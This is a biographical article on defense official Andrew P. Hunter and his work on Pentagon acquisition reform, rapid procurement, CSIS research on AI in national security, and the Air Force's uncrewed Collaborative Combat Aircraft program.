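# Andrew P. Hunter: career and views on defense acquisition and artificial intelligence

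## Work in Congress and on rapid Pentagon purchasing, 1994–2014

Andrew Philip Hunter is an American defense official and policy analyst whose career has centered on one subject, how the United States military buys its equipment. The official word for this is acquisition: the process by which the military decides what equipment it needs, pays for its development, buys it and supports it. Hunter's most senior post was assistant secretary of the Air Force for acquisition, technology and logistics. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Andrew P. Hunter*, his official biography from that period, the job covered more than 550 programs and over $60 billion a year. In outline, his career runs:

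- 1994–1999: aide to Representative John Spratt, after a degree in social studies at Harvard
- 1999–2005: aide to Representative Norm Dicks on national security spending, with a master's in applied economics from Johns Hopkins in 2001
- 2005–2011: staff member of the House Armed Services Committee
- 2011–2012: chief of staff to the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition
- 2012–2014: director of the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell (JRAC), the Pentagon office that coordinates the response to commanders' urgent requests for equipment
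- 2014–2022: senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank
- February 2022–January 2025: Air Force acquisition chief
- Since then: founder and principal of a consultancy, Pax Per Consortia Strategies

Published biographies differ on how long Hunter worked in the House and on the order and dates of his Pentagon jobs. Roosevelt DC's *The Honorable Andrew Hunter* gives 15 years in the House, while Capstone's *Andrew P. Hunter* gives 17. The dated jobs run from 1994 to 2011, so 17 is right. Some short profiles, including CSIS's *Andrew P. Hunter*, list the JRAC job before the chief of staff job, but the Air Force chronology and an older CSIS profile, *Andrew Hunter*, both date the chief of staff job earlier. They differ only on when he took over the JRAC, which the Air Force chronology puts in 2012 and the CSIS profile in 2013.

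### How the Pentagon normally buys a weapon

While Hunter worked in Congress, a weapon purchase normally began with a requirement, a formal statement of what the weapon must do. A military service usually proposed the requirement, and the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, vetted it through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. To fund the program, the service then wrote it into a five-year spending plan, the Secretary of Defense's office reviewed the plan, and Congress approved the funds.

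Once there was a requirement and a budget line, a program manager in the service could hold a competition and sign a development contract with a company. That manager answered to the service acquisition executive, the civilian who oversees all of one service's purchasing programs. On the largest programs, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, technology and logistics also had to approve each major step, or milestone. Engineers tested prototypes, fixed what failed and tested again before officials approved full production.

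Each of these steps has a purpose, but together they cause problems over many years. The best account of those problems from Hunter's time in Congress is the House Armed Services Committee's *Findings and Recommendations* (2010), the final report of a reform panel that he helped to staff. Officials revised the five-year plan only every other year, so a new need often waited two years for its first money, and funding was usually thin for the first few years after that. In those years a manager most needs to pay for systems engineering, early testing, and the rights to technical data that would later allow another company to compete for the work, all of which are easy to put off.

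The panel also described a feedback loop. New fighters and warships are rare, and the next one may be decades away, so everyone in the service who wants a particular capability tries to get it onto the one in development. The extra features delay the program and raise its cost. That leaves fewer programs to compete for, so people try even harder to add their features to those that remain.

The panel's example was the F-22 fighter, which members admitted was an extreme case. The first demonstration contracts dated from 1986, production started in 2001, and the aircraft entered service in 2005. The Air Force spent 15 years developing the plane and expected to produce it for 12. For comparison, the panel put Boeing's 787 airliner at eight years from board approval to airline service, including a two-year delay. Across 96 major programs, congressional auditors had counted $296 billion in cost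 growth and an average delay of 22 months. The panel still declined to call the system a failure, arguing that American forces remained the best equipped in the world.

### In the House, 1994–2011

Hunter came to defense acquisition by working for two members of Congress. He was military legislative assistant and then legislative director for Spratt, a South Carolina Democrat, and worked for Dicks on appropriations, the bills that release money. He also served for a time on the staff of a House select committee that examined how military and commercial dealings with China affected American security. The committee's investigation of Chinese espionage produced what is usually called the Cox Report.

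In 2005 he moved to the Armed Services Committee, which writes the annual defense policy bill. He led its policy staff and handled acquisition policy, the defense industry, technology transfers and export controls. In his *Opening Statement of Andrew Philip Hunter* (2021) to the Senate committee considering him for the Air Force job, he thanked Spratt, Dicks and Ike Skelton, the Armed Services chairman, as mentors.

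Skelton and the committee's senior Republican, John McHugh, set up the Panel on Defense Acquisition Reform in March 2009. Robert Andrews of New Jersey chaired the seven-member panel, which held 14 hearings and two briefings over the next year. The record of one hearing, the House Armed Services Committee's *Can the Department of Defense Protect Taxpayers When It Pays Its Contractors?* (2010), lists Andrew Hunter and John Wason as the panel's professional staff. It also lists a different Hunter, Representative Duncan Hunter of California, who was a member of the panel. The final report states the members' views, and nobody can tell which ideas in it were Andrew Hunter's. It is therefore good evidence of what he worked on for a year but much weaker evidence of what he thought.

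At that October 2009 hearing, Andrews opened with the panel's basic complaint, that too often the government pays a dollar and gets "75 or 80 cents worth of value." He then described two cases from the Defense Contract Audit Agency, whose auditors check what contractors bill. In one, auditors found fault with a large contractor's billing system, helped the company write new billing procedures, and then passed the system in a follow-up audit, so they were partly reviewing their own work. In the other, an auditor who saw signs of fraud asked for more hours and drafted a failing opinion. Her superiors overturned it, marked down her performance appraisal for excessive testing, and took her off the follow-up. The agency later withdrew the audits at issue. Andrews said he did not know whether the cases were typical. Shay Assad, the Pentagon's procurement director, blamed most of the poor work on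 thin staffing. The agency had done more than 30,000 audits in fiscal 2008 with about 4,200 employees.

The House Armed Services Committee panel's broadest finding was that the Pentagon had built its acquisition rules around weapons, even though it now spent most of its acquisition budget on services. These ranged from base catering to intelligence analysis and had grown to about $200 billion a year. A base commander might write the requirement for a services contract with no training in the task. The department also bought information technology poorly, because it used a process designed for hardware. For most of what it bought, the department had no measure of whether it was buying well, so the panel had to rely on anecdotes. In one, the price of an aircraft refrigerator rose from $13,825 to $32,642 in two and a half years, and no system prompted contracting officers to check the old price.

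This explains the panel's main remedy, which was measurement. The members wanted a small Pentagon office, Performance Assessment and Root Cause Analysis, to track every buying organization against goals agreed in advance, with real consequences for success and failure. In April 2010 the committee turned the recommendations into a bill with a title built to spell IMPROVE. The accompanying report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Implementing Management for Performance and Related Reforms to Obtain Value in Every* (2010), shows how closely the bill tracked the panel's findings:

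- Each part of the acquisition system would face an assessment at least once a year, on cost, quality, delivery, workforce and how well it carried out policy.
- Each service acquisition executive would set a minimum standard and a target for every measure.
- Other sections covered requirements for services, training and incentives for the workforce, the Pentagon's inability to pass an audit, and ways to bring in more companies.

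Congress included a version of the bill in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2011, which became law in January 2011. The Senate did not pass the bill separately.

Four years later, Hunter sat on a panel with several veterans of acquisition reform, two of whom gave mixed verdicts on it, according to the transcript, the Brookings Institution's *Moore's Law Goes to War* (2014). Jon Etherton, a former Senate staffer then at a defense industry association, thought the wave of reforms Congress had mandated starting in about 2005 or 2006 had begun to show good results on major weapons programs, but said people were now asking whether the Pentagon could afford the process itself. Tom Sisti, another former congressional aide, called the history of reform "procurement Groundhog Day" because each commission rediscovers much the same problems. Neither judged the IMPROVE provisions separately,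 which would be hard to do given how many changes Congress made in those years.

### Urgent needs and the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell

Hunter left Congress in 2011 to become chief of staff to Ashton Carter, then the under secretary for acquisition, and stayed on under Carter's successor, Frank Kendall, who later became Air Force secretary. He then took over the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell (JRAC), which handles requests for what commanders "often discover they need after yearly budgets have been set," according to Federal News Network's *Andrew Hunter, Director, Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell* (2014). These requests are formally called urgent operational needs.

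Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz had ordered the creation of the office in September 2004, when roadside bombs were killing American troops in Iraq. DVIDS's *Acquisition Cell to Speed Up Responses to Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2004) describes the office's original procedure. A request on its first list, for protection against those bombs, shows how the procedure was meant to work.

A general in the field signs the request, the Joint Staff confirms it, and it reaches the JRAC by classified email. The office's staff look for a product already on the market, work out which organization can buy it, and remove any obstacles to the purchase. The office does not develop products or have its own purchasing process. To make this work possible, Wolfowitz told every service and command to name one person with the authority to commit the whole organization. The goal was to act on the request within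 48 hours, or 14 days at most, and to deliver the goods within four months. The commander would be told if the request was refused.

Much of the delay came from habit. Robert Buhrkuhl, the first director, said that many of the legal requirements that slow contracts do not apply in wartime, especially to small purchases, and that commanders and even acquisition experts often did not realize this. Congress had also given the Secretary of Defense a rapid acquisition authority to waive purchasing rules when troops needed equipment to prevent combat deaths. Wolfowitz complained in his memo that the department's organizations were reluctant to use the flexibility they had.

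By Hunter's time the office had a decade of practice. At the Brookings Institution, he said he thought it worked partly because his staff were in constant contact with the people who made the requests. They could tell a commander that they could deliver about 75 percent of a request, and he estimated that the commander said yes 99 times in 100. In the normal process the requirement is much harder to reopen, so a program can spend years trying to meet the remaining 25 percent. He also credited flexible funding. The Iraq and Afghanistan wars had their own budget account, for overseas contingency operations, and with help from Congress the department could quickly shift funds to needs that nobody had planned for.

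The last element was that the services did not expect to maintain the equipment for the next 30 years, which was part of the reason they went along with fast purchases. If they did not want it after the war, they could get rid of it. Hunter said that buying was fast partly because it put off questions about upkeep that officials have to answer at the start of a normal program. He also said that the rapid process had had failures, but he did not name any.

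The House Armed Services Committee panel had raised a bigger doubt in 2010, that rapid buying worked best when the Secretary of Defense was personally involved. The standard example of success is the mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP), an armored truck that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq. Secretary Robert Gates had to put a great deal of his own effort into getting it built, and a secretary can do that for a few programs but not for every request. The Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers, had proposed a new agency for rapid buying, but the panel preferred to speed up the ordinary system first and then see what was left for such an agency to do.

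Hunter's position was partly a response to this problem. Besides running the JRAC, he was executive secretary of the Warfighter Senior Integration Group, a body of senior officials meant to get timely decisions on urgent problems in supporting troops. In effect, the group extended the Secretary's attention to more cases.

### The *Cape Ray*

In 2014 the United States destroyed precursor chemicals from Syria's weapons stockpile at sea, aboard the *Cape Ray*. Hunter liked to cite this case, which was unrelated to Iraq or Afghanistan. He told reporters in the Department of Defense's *Rapid Acquisition Cell Chief Says Mission Will Continue* that the department bought no new systems for the job. The Army already had the technology to neutralize chemical agents by mixing them with water and other reagents until they break down, and the Navy's Military Sealift Command had a ship with a civilian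 crew. The task was to install the Army's mobile system on the ship and make it work there. Nobody had done this with the system before, according to NCMA's *We're Going to be Learning Forever*, a later profile of Hunter in a contracting magazine.

Hunter said that his people had begun studying the mission "long before there was any kind of agreement" on the chemicals. By the time diplomats reached one, the engineers had already chosen the technology, so the department could assemble the system within a few months. Hunter also said he would like to believe that this head start helped bring the agreement about, because negotiators knew someone could do the job. That is possible, but he gave no evidence for it.

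He called the operation a prototype for rapid acquisition. It is certainly a clear example of adapting mature equipment to a new use, but it is a poor guide to anything that needs years of development. It also had advantages that most requests lack: a single mission with an end date, no decades of upkeep to plan for, and, as Hunter noted, worldwide attention. The JRAC's more ordinary work was probably a better test. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Head of DOD Rapid Acquisition Shop Leaves Pentagon* credits the office with helping to field new airborne sensors and data links between aircraft and ground troops, the kind of surveillance equipment that commanders constantly request.

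### Rewriting the rules, and leaving

The Pentagon's main rule book for acquisition is Instruction 5000.02. Kendall had it revised while Hunter worked for him, but Hunter's share of the revision is not entirely clear. The moderator at the Brookings Institution introduced him as the man Kendall had charged with revising it. Hunter described a narrower role. He said officials rewriting the instruction kept running into statutes that prevented the changes Kendall wanted, so Kendall set up a group to review the statutes, and Hunter was working with people from the services on proposals for Congress. According to the older CSIS biography, he led that group. Hunter can therefore be credited with the legislative work, but the instruction is better described as Kendall's project, in which Hunter had a part.

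The team interviewed program managers about what had helped and what had frustrated them. They complained most about the paperwork before each milestone, where the law required officials to certify a checklist of items and the department built a process around every certification. Hunter also counted four separate oversight systems inside the Pentagon, and the manager of a business software program could answer to three at once. He wanted to merge the four into one review. Etherton dates the start of Congress's wave of mandates to about the time Hunter joined the committee staff.

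Hunter disagreed with some of the other speakers about software. Jacques Gansler, a former under secretary, argued that information technology needed its own version of the 5000 rules because development took years at the Pentagon and months in the technology industry. Hunter thought a separate track would become a second rigid system, only slightly better suited to software. He pointed out that almost everything the military buys now contains software, so many programs would end up going through both reviews. His example was the Joint Tactical Radio System, a government-led effort to develop one family of software-defined radios for jets, helicopters, vehicles and soldiers. Commercial radio makers overtook the program while it was still working toward its original specifications. The Army then switched to buying radios competitively from those companies and planning for regular upgrades.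 It made this change within the existing rules, which supports Hunter's view, but the example also supports Gansler's, because the Army had already spent heavily on technology that was out of date.

One addition to 5000.02, Enclosure 13, did come directly from the JRAC's experience. It set rules for rapidly acquiring equipment that the department could field in less than two years. Hunter told Federal News Network that, before then, people kept hearing that rapid buying was possible and asking where to find the rules. The enclosure largely recorded what his office and others were already doing.

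Hunter announced his departure for CSIS on October 23, 2014, as the war in Afghanistan was winding down and reporters were asking whether the office still had a purpose. He argued that it did, because demand for surveillance equipment was not going to fall. In 2003, he said, many in the acquisition workforce had doubted that the Pentagon could deliver anything within a year, but they now knew it could, and he thought that lesson was worth keeping. When a reporter asked whether a new annex to an old document could change the culture of so large a bureaucracy, he conceded that it "can't lock in the progress we've achieved," but said it could make clear to program managers that moving fast was still allowed and expected.

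That claim is modest, and sensible given that much of the office's speed depended on experienced staff and quick funding, which the enclosure could not supply. Experienced staff were retiring. Hunter expected the war account that had made quick funding possible to go away at some point, and in June 2014 the department was still trying to build support for a replacement.

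## Research at CSIS on artificial intelligence and the defense industry, 2014–2022

At CSIS, Hunter directed the Defense-Industrial Initiatives Group, which studied the companies that supply the military and the government's rules for buying from them. His biography in Federal News Network's *Interviews with leaders* (2019) lists his subjects as emerging technologies, acquisition policy, industrial policy and sequestration (automatic budget cuts under a 2011 law). His CSIS publication list also includes work on arms exports, 3-D printed guns and, in March 2020, the effect of COVID-19 on defense supply chains.

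Thales USA, the American arm of a French defense and electronics company, paid for the group's project on artificial intelligence (AI). Thales describes the resulting report as independent.

### The AI ecosystem

The researchers held roundtables with people in the defense community, and CSIS released the report in November 2018. Lindsey Sheppard, an associate fellow at CSIS, was the first-named author. Hunter directed the study, and Robert Karlen and Leonardo Balieiro were the other authors.

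Most of the excitement at the time was about machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a person. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, by Hunter, Sheppard and colleagues, starts from AI's limits, describing it as "highly problem-specific and context-dependent" and saying that progress in one field had proved very hard to carry over even to closely related ones.

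If success with one use of AI does not transfer to another, an agency has to do a lot of work for each new use. It needs people who know both the mission and the technique, data about that particular problem, and a way to tell whether the answers are reliable. It also needs budgets and policies that let the work continue. Hunter and his coauthors called all of this the AI ecosystem, and they thought enthusiasm for AI had led people to overlook how much depends on it.

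An example comes from Erin Hawley of DataRobot, a machine learning company, who spoke on the panel that introduced the report. In *Nurturing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an article from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, Hawley proposed using software on the government's backlog of security clearance applications. The software would learn from past decisions and, within hours, sort tens of thousands of applicants into those likely to pass and those who need a closer look. Most of the problems that could arise are outside the algorithm. The old decisions may be in several agencies' files, in incompatible formats, and may contain mistakes that the software will copy. An official also still has to know when to distrust the results.

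Sheppard, writing alone in The Hill, made the same point with a successful example in *AI is a national security priority*. Project Maven, a Pentagon image recognition project, worked because the department already had a large amount of data when the technology became good enough to use it.

On its project page, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, the CSIS team called most organizations "woefully underinvested" in the supporting structures and said this "creates a debt that must be paid up-front." The metaphor comes from software engineering, where "technical debt" means an early shortcut that makes later changes more expensive. An agency that never organized its records has to do so before it can train an AI system on them, and it will have little to show for that spending in the meantime.

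The recommendations to the government follow from this:

- **Hiring:** reform hiring authorities and the processing of security clearances, so that agencies can bring in skilled staff and contractors.
- **Software budgets:** change budgeting so that programs can buy software that is still in development and keep revising it.
- **Spreading bets:** work with small and medium-sized data science firms as well as the technology and defense giants, because nobody could know where the breakthroughs would come from.
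- **Early research:** pay for research that companies neglect because it may never be commercially viable.
- **Verification:** develop tools to explain what an AI system does, secure it, and check that it meets its specification and does the job its users need.
- **Allies:** start with partner countries that already share objectives, equipment and data agreements, and protect the private AI sector from attacks and harmful investment.

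The paper's advice on allies is the closest to the interests of its French-owned sponsor, though it is also fairly standard American policy. The hiring and budget recommendations were similar to the House panel's 2010 findings. The demand for verification tools was more specific to AI. The paper argued that the need for transparency varies with how a system is used, but that users must understand how an adversary could fool it.

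### Hunter on data, China and spreading bets

In remarks to INFORMS, Hunter went a little further than the report, favoring diversification across methods as well as companies. He said "we shouldn't limit our imaginations to the way machine learning is done today." He was also skeptical of IBM's Watson, then a famous AI product, and asked whether the name referred to one algorithm, a suite of them, or a suite with people helping it. Researchers who had worked with Watson reported that people had to prepare a great deal of data before it was useful.

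Hunter worried most about classified data, which separate organizations guard closely and seldom share. He said the Chinese government owns all the data and can combine it freely, so the United States "may be on the wrong side of the openness issue." He added that American companies collect and share an astonishing amount of personal data. His warning has not held up well as a forecast about AI in general, since in late 2026 the strongest models are American and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. His concern about secrecy is more convincing for military uses, because public data can't replace classified sensor recordings.

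David Sparrow, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, raised a harder problem on the same panel, saying of AI that "we don't know how to test." If the Army wants artillery shells that fail less than once in 10 million shots, it can't fire 100 million of them to check. Engineers instead use a theory of how shells fail to choose which conditions to test. Sparrow said there was no such theory for AI, whose outputs he compared to hunches.

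The report's influence is hard to measure because other people were recommending much the same things. In February 2019 the White House issued an executive order on AI and the Pentagon released an AI strategy, and Sheppard thought both advanced the ecosystem idea. Hunter discussed the idea again that June with Zachary Lemnios, a former Pentagon research chief then at IBM, on the IBM Center for The Business of Government's radio program *Andrew Hunter, CSIS and Zach Lemnios, IBM on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

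### How the report has aged

The premise that AI is problem-specific was reasonable in 2018 but is now out of date. Developers train general-purpose models on broad data, and the same model can draft a report, write code or summarize a file without separate training for each job.

This weakens the argument but does not refute it. An agency can now start with a general model instead of training one for each task, so it needs less labeled data and fewer specialists to build models. But it still has to give the model access to its records, and it needs people who know the mission well enough to notice a bad answer.

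The call for better ways to establish reliability has held up best. General-purpose models make Sparrow's difficulty worse because evaluators can't test all the thousands of uses people can put them to, whereas a tool that finds buildings in satellite images has only one task to check.

Whether the advice to spread bets was right depends on what the bets were for. Small data science firms did not produce the leading general models, which now require more money and computing power than such firms can raise. But of two companies that now lead the field, OpenAI was a young research laboratory in 2018 and Anthropic did not yet exist. A Pentagon that had bet only on the largest companies of the day would have missed both, so the paper was right that nobody could predict the winners.

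The better reason for spreading investments today is to avoid depending on a few suppliers. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), wants the government to define acceptable levels of concentration in AI markets and to support American open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* cites preliminary evidence that open models could give the Pentagon more suppliers and make systems easier to maintain, and calls for further work on the cost. Small firms could adapt and test these models without training their own, a narrower but probably more realistic role than the one described in the 2018 report.

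### Buying faster, and buying software

Hunter had worked on the budget problem before the AI report. In October 2015 he testified at a House Armed Services Committee hearing, published as *Shortening the Defense Acquisition Cycle* (2016). He began with the old saying "Faster, better, cheaper: Pick any two." He said that if Congress wanted speed, it would have to accept lower performance or a higher price. During the Cold War the government had often put performance first, as with the B-2 bomber, which was expensive because it was innovative in almost every way.

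He repeated the lessons he had drawn from the JRAC, beginning with flexible funding. He also proposed what he called adaptable systems, equipment designed to change over its life so that planners do not have to make decisions for the next 30 years at the start. His example was the Predator drone, which had changed enormously after the military first used it. In written answers he said that programs should have a chance to add new technology at least every six months; on many programs those chances came years apart.

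He also told the committee that Frank Kendall had asked the officials who set requirements for the Combat Rescue Helicopter how much more they would pay for the performance they hoped for than for the minimum they would accept. Their answer, only about 10 percent, surprised the buyers. He said that including this figure in the request for bids decisively affected how companies weighed cost against capability.

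David Chu, president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, questioned whether weapons were taking longer to field. He found no trend in 25 to 30 years of Pentagon data, in which programs took a fairly steady eight to nine years from start to first operational use. He thought a few very large, slow programs, such as the F-22 and F-35 fighters, had given people a different impression. Chu wanted the committee to look for the best schedule for each need, which was not always the shortest. The Pentagon had bought MRAP trucks quickly, decided not to keep them, and discarded about $40 billion worth of equipment.

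Hunter had already allowed for that kind of cost in his opening trade-off. He had less of an answer to Paul Francis of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Francis said programs win funding by overpromising performance and understating cost and schedule, so everyone involved has a reason to keep doing it. Flexible funding and adaptable designs would not remove that incentive. Francis wanted Congress to make an example of a few weak programs by denying them funding.

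Hunter and two colleagues developed the adaptable systems idea further in *Acquisition of Software-Defined Hardware-Based Adaptable Systems* (McQuade, Hunter and Moore, 2019), which looked at equipment whose hardware stays much the same while new software changes what it does. A single device that sends and receives signals can serve as a radio, a radar and a jammer. The Navy had moved its Aegis ship combat system partway to this model by separating the software from the hardware, so it could update the software every two years and the hardware every four. Upgrades to traditional weapons usually came five or more years apart, according to Acquisition Talk, a podcast that interviewed Hunter about the research.

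The authors traced the difficulty to a few specific rules:

- Congress provides separate money for research, for production, and for operations and maintenance. An adaptable system is in all three stages at once, so its managers keep having to ask permission to move funds.
- The standard progress measure, earned value management, divides a program into fixed packages of work and credits each one on completion. If the content of the packages keeps changing, the measure stops meaning much.
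- A fixed-price development contract gives both sides a strong reason to stick to the original terms. The authors thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to run an adaptable program under one.

They recommended open technical standards, short development cycles with early testing by users, and a separate lane for adaptable systems in the Pentagon's acquisition rules. The last recommendation is hard to reconcile with Hunter's 2014 opposition to a separate track for information technology. Adaptable systems are a narrower category than information technology, but a manager would still have to decide which programs qualify.

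Northrop Grumman paid for the study, as Hunter, Moore and McQuade disclosed in the final version, published under the same title in August 2019. One of its success stories is the Battlefield Airborne Communications Node, an airborne relay that lets otherwise incompatible radios and data links work together. It began as a response to an urgent operational need, and the Air Force had four within 16 months. Northrop Grumman makes the relay and is the source of the 16-month figure. Contractors also have their own reasons to dislike fixed-price development, since it leaves them to pay for overruns. The study's reasoning about changing software is still sound, but its choice of examples deserves some caution.

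### In defense of the rule book and the war account

Hunter twice used a CSIS series on bad ideas in national security to defend something unpopular. In December 2018, in CSIS's *Bad Idea*, he defended the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rule book for government contracts. Some reformers wanted to abolish it or exempt the Pentagon from it. Others wanted to use only other transaction agreements, a type of contract that avoids most of the usual rules.

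Hunter replied that much of the criticism of the FAR was misdirected. Layers of Pentagon review came from Instruction 5000.02, and many unpopular clauses came from statutes that would remain in force without the FAR. Contracting officers also rely on the FAR's tested wording for millions of routine purchases and would otherwise have to write their own. Hunter argued that if other transaction agreements had to handle routine purchases too, they would gradually take on the same clauses and lose the flexibility that made them useful.

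Hunter did want a lighter Federal Acquisition Regulation, with fewer mandatory clauses and better rules for commercial technology. In April 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul to leave only what the law requires or is otherwise essential. Nick Wakeman, editor-in-chief of Washington Technology, said the first changes would "significantly shrink" the regulation (quoted in George Mason University, 2025). The overhaul cuts more than Hunter proposed but keeps a common rule book, so it does not test his warning about having none.

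Hunter (2019), in *CSIS Bad Idea*, defended Overseas Contingency Operations (OCO) funding, the war account that had made much of the JRAC's speed possible. The regular defense budget covers a unit's salaries and training, while OCO covered the extra cost of sending the unit to war, such as transport, fuel and danger pay. As one example of OCO's flexibility, he cited funding for Afghan forces, whose size and equipment changed too quickly for a five-year plan.

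By then OCO was also paying for many other things. The spending caps Congress set in 2011 did not apply to it, and critics called it a "slush fund," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overseas Contingency Operations Funding*. Dorminey (2018), in *CBO Calls Foul on the Wartime Expense Fund*, cites a Congressional Budget Office finding that since 2006 at least $50 billion a year had gone to activities that would continue without a war. For fiscal 2020 the Trump administration requested $165 billion on top of a regular defense budget of $545 billion, according to The Washington Times (2019). Congress had provided $77 billion the year before.

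Hunter called the 2020 request "particularly egregious" but blamed the people who filled and oversaw the account, including members of Congress who now wanted to abolish it. He pointed out that OCO had been a reform. Before fiscal 2010, Congress paid for the wars through hurried emergency bills, and in 2009 it used one to buy eight C-17 transport aircraft that the Pentagon had not requested. Senator John McCain demanded that war requests arrive with the regular budget, where Congress could examine them properly. Hunter argued that the emergency bills would return without OCO.

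His warning about emergency bills is stronger than his claim that the account was blameless. The account's exemption from the caps was a design flaw because it rewarded moving ordinary spending into the account. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, notes in its *Testimony on the Need to End the Overseas Contingency Operations Account* that money outside the regular budget made up only about 2 percent of Pentagon spending from 1970 to 2000. The department had therefore once managed with far less of this money, though it was not fighting two long wars at once in those years.

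### Competing with China

In January 2020 Hunter returned to the House Armed Services Committee to testify about China. In *DOD's Role in Competing with China*, Hunter (2020) said that commerce would probably decide the competition more than military strength would. He said the Pentagon still had to build specialized weapons such as nuclear systems, catch up quickly when China got ahead and, perhaps most important, stay close to commercial technology companies.

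Hunter did not think China had found a better way to buy weapons. An unpublished CSIS assessment suggested that China took about as long as the United States to develop a new system. China had growing budgets, lower costs and stolen designs, but weaker manufacturing and less experience. Its greatest advances usually came in fields where it was already commercially successful, such as shipbuilding and electronics.

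On AI, Hunter cited the 2018 report to argue that the Pentagon could help the whole economy by improving methods for testing new technology. He took Google's withdrawal from Project Maven as a sign that the department could lose access to commercial expertise, although he thought cooperation was growing overall. His main criticism was that most of a three-year rise in Pentagon investment went to existing production lines and military prototypes, with much less for technologies, such as AI, that the department had called vital in its own strategy.

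The House Armed Services Committee hearing record *Department of Defense's Role in Competing with China* (2020) contains Hunter's clearest explanation of why the budget process suits software so badly. A program might have 20 possible features, five of which will turn out to be critical. Developers learn which five when they start writing the code, which takes weeks, but the budget request was submitted about two years earlier. Hunter told the committee that Congress had given the Pentagon many ways to sign contracts faster but had done almost nothing comparable to change how it could use the money.

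## Air Force acquisition chief: uncrewed combat aircraft and their software, 2022–2025

President Biden nominated Hunter to run Air Force acquisition in July 2021, and the Senate confirmed him in February 2022. The U.S. Air Force's *Hunter swears in as Air Force acquisition lead* dates the vote to February 3, while other sources give February 2. He took the oath on February 7 and immediately also became acting under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment, the Pentagon's top acquisition post. He held that post until April, when Biden's nominee William LaPlante, a former Air Force acquisition chief, took over. The Pentagon press secretary, John Kirby, listed duties ranging from contract administration to nuclear weapons and predicted "a fairly big inbox," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Andrew Hunter Takes Over USAF Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics*.

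Hunter succeeded Will Roper as the Air Force's service acquisition executive. He oversaw research, development and purchasing, and was the principal adviser on them to the Air Force secretary and chief of staff. The annual budget he oversaw was about $54 billion when he arrived and, according to his Air Force biography, more than $60 billion by November 2023. He also oversaw space programs until May 2022, when Frank Calvelli became the separate acquisition executive for space, a post Congress had created in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020. Calvelli's military deputy, Major General Steve Whitney, said no other federal department had two acquisition executives.

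### Why the Air Force wanted uncrewed fighters

Hunter considers the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) one of his signature achievements as acquisition chief. It is an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters under partly autonomous control. The Air Force wanted it because its fleet was shrinking and aging. By 2022 the fleet was less than half its 1990 size, and roughly 80 percent of the fighters had exceeded their designed service lives, according to *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a largely favorable analysis from CSIS, Hunter's former employer. In September 2021 General Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, said the existing fighters would not succeed in plausible conflicts with China over Taiwan.

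The Air Force could not afford to fix this with more crewed fighters. On average, the price of a new-generation fighter has risen more than tenfold every 20 years. Frank Kendall, by then Air Force secretary, said the next fighter would cost "multiple hundreds of millions" of dollars per aircraft. Crewed fighters also take a long time to develop and build. The F-35 reached full-rate production 23 years after the Pentagon awarded the contract, and each new F-35 still takes two to three years from order to delivery.

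An uncrewed aircraft needs no life support, cockpit displays or escape system. Designers can also give it fewer jobs than the F-35, whose many roles CSIS blames for much of its cost and complexity. In the U.S. Air Force's *Senior Leaders hold Background Briefing on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022), four generals explained how they would use such an aircraft. Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel, a fighter pilot, described it as an extra weapons bay and more sensors for a pilot who would otherwise run short of missiles. Major General Scott Jobe added that commanders could take risks with it that they would not take with a person on board.

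Jobe said the planners had kept their first aims modest: "We did not swing for the fences. We went for a base hit." They wanted behaviors that real aircraft could already perform. F-22 and F-35 pilots had practiced controlling the uncrewed aircraft in simulations, including intercepting enemy planes and firing missiles.

Hunter thought the Air Force could move fast on CCA because it could build on earlier work. In *Answering the Warfighters' Needs* (2023), Air & Space Forces Magazine's transcript of a panel that March, he said nobody can "roll out of bed one day" and acquire a complex weapon in five years. That earlier work came from Skyborg, an Air Force Research Laboratory program for autonomous flight, and from companies that had been flying their own designs for years. The Air Force had already flown Skyborg's core software on four types of aircraft.

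### Buying the software separately

On many military aircraft, one company builds the airframe and also controls the software and the connections between them. If another company later writes better software, the Air Force cannot install it without the manufacturer's help, and the manufacturer can charge a high price for that help. This is called vendor lock. Hunter told the 2023 panel that slow programs tend to begin with one high-stakes competition, held perhaps once a decade, after which the government has to work with a single supplier for years.

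For CCA, the Air Force held separate competitions for the aircraft and the mission autonomy, the software that works out how to carry out a task. The two products have to fit together, so the program also needed a government reference architecture, a set of technical standards that the government controls. CSIS quotes Hunter describing the one for CCA as "the government controls that defines standards and interfaces and interoperability among platforms." Aircraft makers and software companies both work to those standards, so in principle the Air Force can replace either product without replacing the other.

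The architecture also helps with safety certification. Certifying aircraft software takes a lot of time and labor, so once a program is certified, both the government and the contractor have a reason to stop changing the code. With CCA, the government can mark some of the software as certified and largely fixed, then add separate modules without putting the certification at risk. In 2019, Hunter and his coauthors had praised a similar approach in the Navy's Aegis system.

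More than 30 companies helped develop the standards. CSIS thought this would help keep the architecture from reflecting only one organization's expertise and then stagnating. CSIS also warned officials not to let the standards grow into detailed requirements that would limit what companies could invent.

CSIS preferred buying aircraft and their software separately, because the government might otherwise have to accept poor software to get a good aircraft, and because a small software company can't easily afford to build jets. As evidence that this could work, CSIS cited Shield AI, which makes autonomous flight software called Hivemind. Its chief executive said the company had integrated Hivemind with another manufacturer's uncrewed jet in 180 days. That is encouraging, but it is a company's account of one project. Separate purchases also require someone to make two companies' products work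 together and determine who is at fault when they don't. There is a reasonable case for keeping hardware and software together, since Apple, the Chinese drone maker DJI and SpaceX all design both and have done well with it.

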